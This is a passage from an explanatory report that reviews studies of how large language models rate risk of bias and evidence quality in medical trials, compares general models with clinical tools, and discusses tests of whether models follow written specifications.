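Early results were poor. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review of these experiments, reports an overall kappa of 0.16 between ChatGPT-4 and Cochrane's authors on 157 trials. ChatGPT-4o reached 0.24 on 100 trials from leading journals and 0.43 on 61 trials in newborns. The highest of these scores is similar to what pairs of experienced human reviewers achieved with GRADE.

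The overall figures don't show the large differences between domains. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compares models' ratings with ratings from Cochrane reviews and from a separate group of reviewers. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* includes a measure of how consistently OpenAI's o3-mini-high rated 29 trials.

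| Domain | Match with Cochrane | Match with separate reviewers | Consistency of o3-mini-high (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 75% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Departures from the assigned treatment | 50–58% | 55–65% | 0.39 |
| Missing data | 70% | 84% | 0.56 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 68% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Selective reporting | 74% | 94% | 0.85 |

In both studies, the models did worst at assessing departures from the assigned treatment. Papers usually state how researchers assigned patients, but readers often have to infer whether doctors or patients changed the treatment afterwards and whether that affected the result. The assessment also depends on whether the review is about the effect of being assigned a treatment or of taking it, a distinction that also applies to being invited to have a colonoscopy and having one.

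The table also shows that the human ratings are an unreliable standard for judging the models. On selective reporting, the models matched the separate reviewers 94% of the time and Cochrane 74% of the time, so the two groups of humans must have disagreed with each other on at least 20% of the ratings.

*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* directly compares the model's agreement with human reviewers to the agreement between pairs of humans. The model's overall agreement was well above that of some human pairs, but below the roughly 80% reached by the best pairs. In judging random assignment, the model was about as good as a second human.

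Other checklists produce similar results. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* finds that ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 matched human ratings more closely on simple scoring schemes than on RoB 2 and AMSTAR 2 (a checklist for systematic reviews), which both require several linked judgements. In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored studies in 1,423 articles. Their agreement with humans ranged from 0.24 to 0.81 depending on the domain, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was generally lowest for sampling, data analysis and the validity of the study's measurements.

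The gap isn't always large. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) examines a checklist of what observational studies should report. Overall agreement among models, reviewers and the studies' own authors was 85%, and it was only slightly lower for items about methods than for items about presentation. But completing such a checklist mostly involves checking whether a paper mentions something, which is easier than judging whether the researchers did it well. Also, only 17 articles were suitable for the analysis.

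The direction of a model's errors matters as well as their number. Descamps, Resche‐Rigon and colleagues (2025) note in *Variability and Advancements in ChatGPT Risk of Bias Assessments* that the test on 100 trials suggested ChatGPT-4o's default ratings may be too optimistic. Random errors would partly cancel across a review, but a model that regularly misses bias would make whole bodies of evidence look more certain than they are.

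More detailed instructions may help. In *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, researchers gave ChatGPT-4o several prompts and then asked it to re-evaluate its ratings. Its overall agreement with Cochrane's authors was moderate, but agreement was slight in the 100-trial test, which used a single prompt. The two studies rated different trials, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that the instructions made the difference.

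Developers of Core GRADE, writing for the EBHC Conference, accept that AI can speed up the technical steps but argue that it can't yet replace the judgement GRADE requires. They have an interest in that judgement remaining necessary, but the uneven results on bias, which is only one part of a GRADE rating, support their view of the models tested so far.

### General models against clinical tools

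On 12 June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two commercial clinical tools (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI), which answer doctors' questions from selected medical sources. The general models did better in all three parts, according to the emergency physician John Lee in hitdoc's *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth*, although one might expect the clinical tools to weigh evidence better.

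None of the parts isolates how well a system weighs evidence. The first used multiple-choice exam questions, which mainly test knowledge and which the models may have seen in training. The second used HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, and a panel of language models graded the answers. The panel included models from companies whose systems were being tested, and an OpenAI model ranked first.

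In the third, more relevant part, twelve clinicians scored answers to 100 real clinical questions on a four-point scale, with three clinicians scoring each item. Their agreement on the individual scores was only 0.10 to 0.20 on a measure similar to kappa. Lee reports that they agreed much better once the researchers reduced the scores to acceptable or unacceptable. So the clinicians could recognise a bad answer, but their finer rankings are less trustworthy.

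The comparison was also between whole products, so a general model might win because it knows more, writes more clearly or finds better sources, even if it is no better at weighing them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give every system the same studies, as Polzak and colleagues did, and then change only the quality of one study.

### Do models follow a specification?

In March 2026, OpenAI released its test scenarios for the Model Spec as Model Spec Evals, with a small number of examples for each rule. OpenAI reports that its newer models comply with the spec more often and believes most of the improvement is real.

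A few examples can show whether a model refuses a forbidden request, but they reveal little about its calibration. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of ten answers, when such answers are right only 75% of the time. It would still get at least nine right in about a quarter of tests. With 100 answers, it would almost never get at least 90 right. OpenAI also runs separate, more targeted tests, including some on truthfulness, and says that calibrated expression of uncertainty may need different training methods from other behaviour.

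Conflicting rules are harder to follow. In the experiment on drug labels, nine models did barely better than chance when they had to choose between contradictory clinical rules. In October 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues published a broader test, *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They generated scenarios in which a model could not satisfy two legitimate principles at once, and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

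Zhang and colleagues found that such disagreement often pointed to a fault in the rules, such as a contradiction or an ambiguous passage. Most of their scenarios concern values, so the result may not fully apply to rules about evidence. But a clause such as Anthropic's "good reason" to disagree with experts is also ambiguous.
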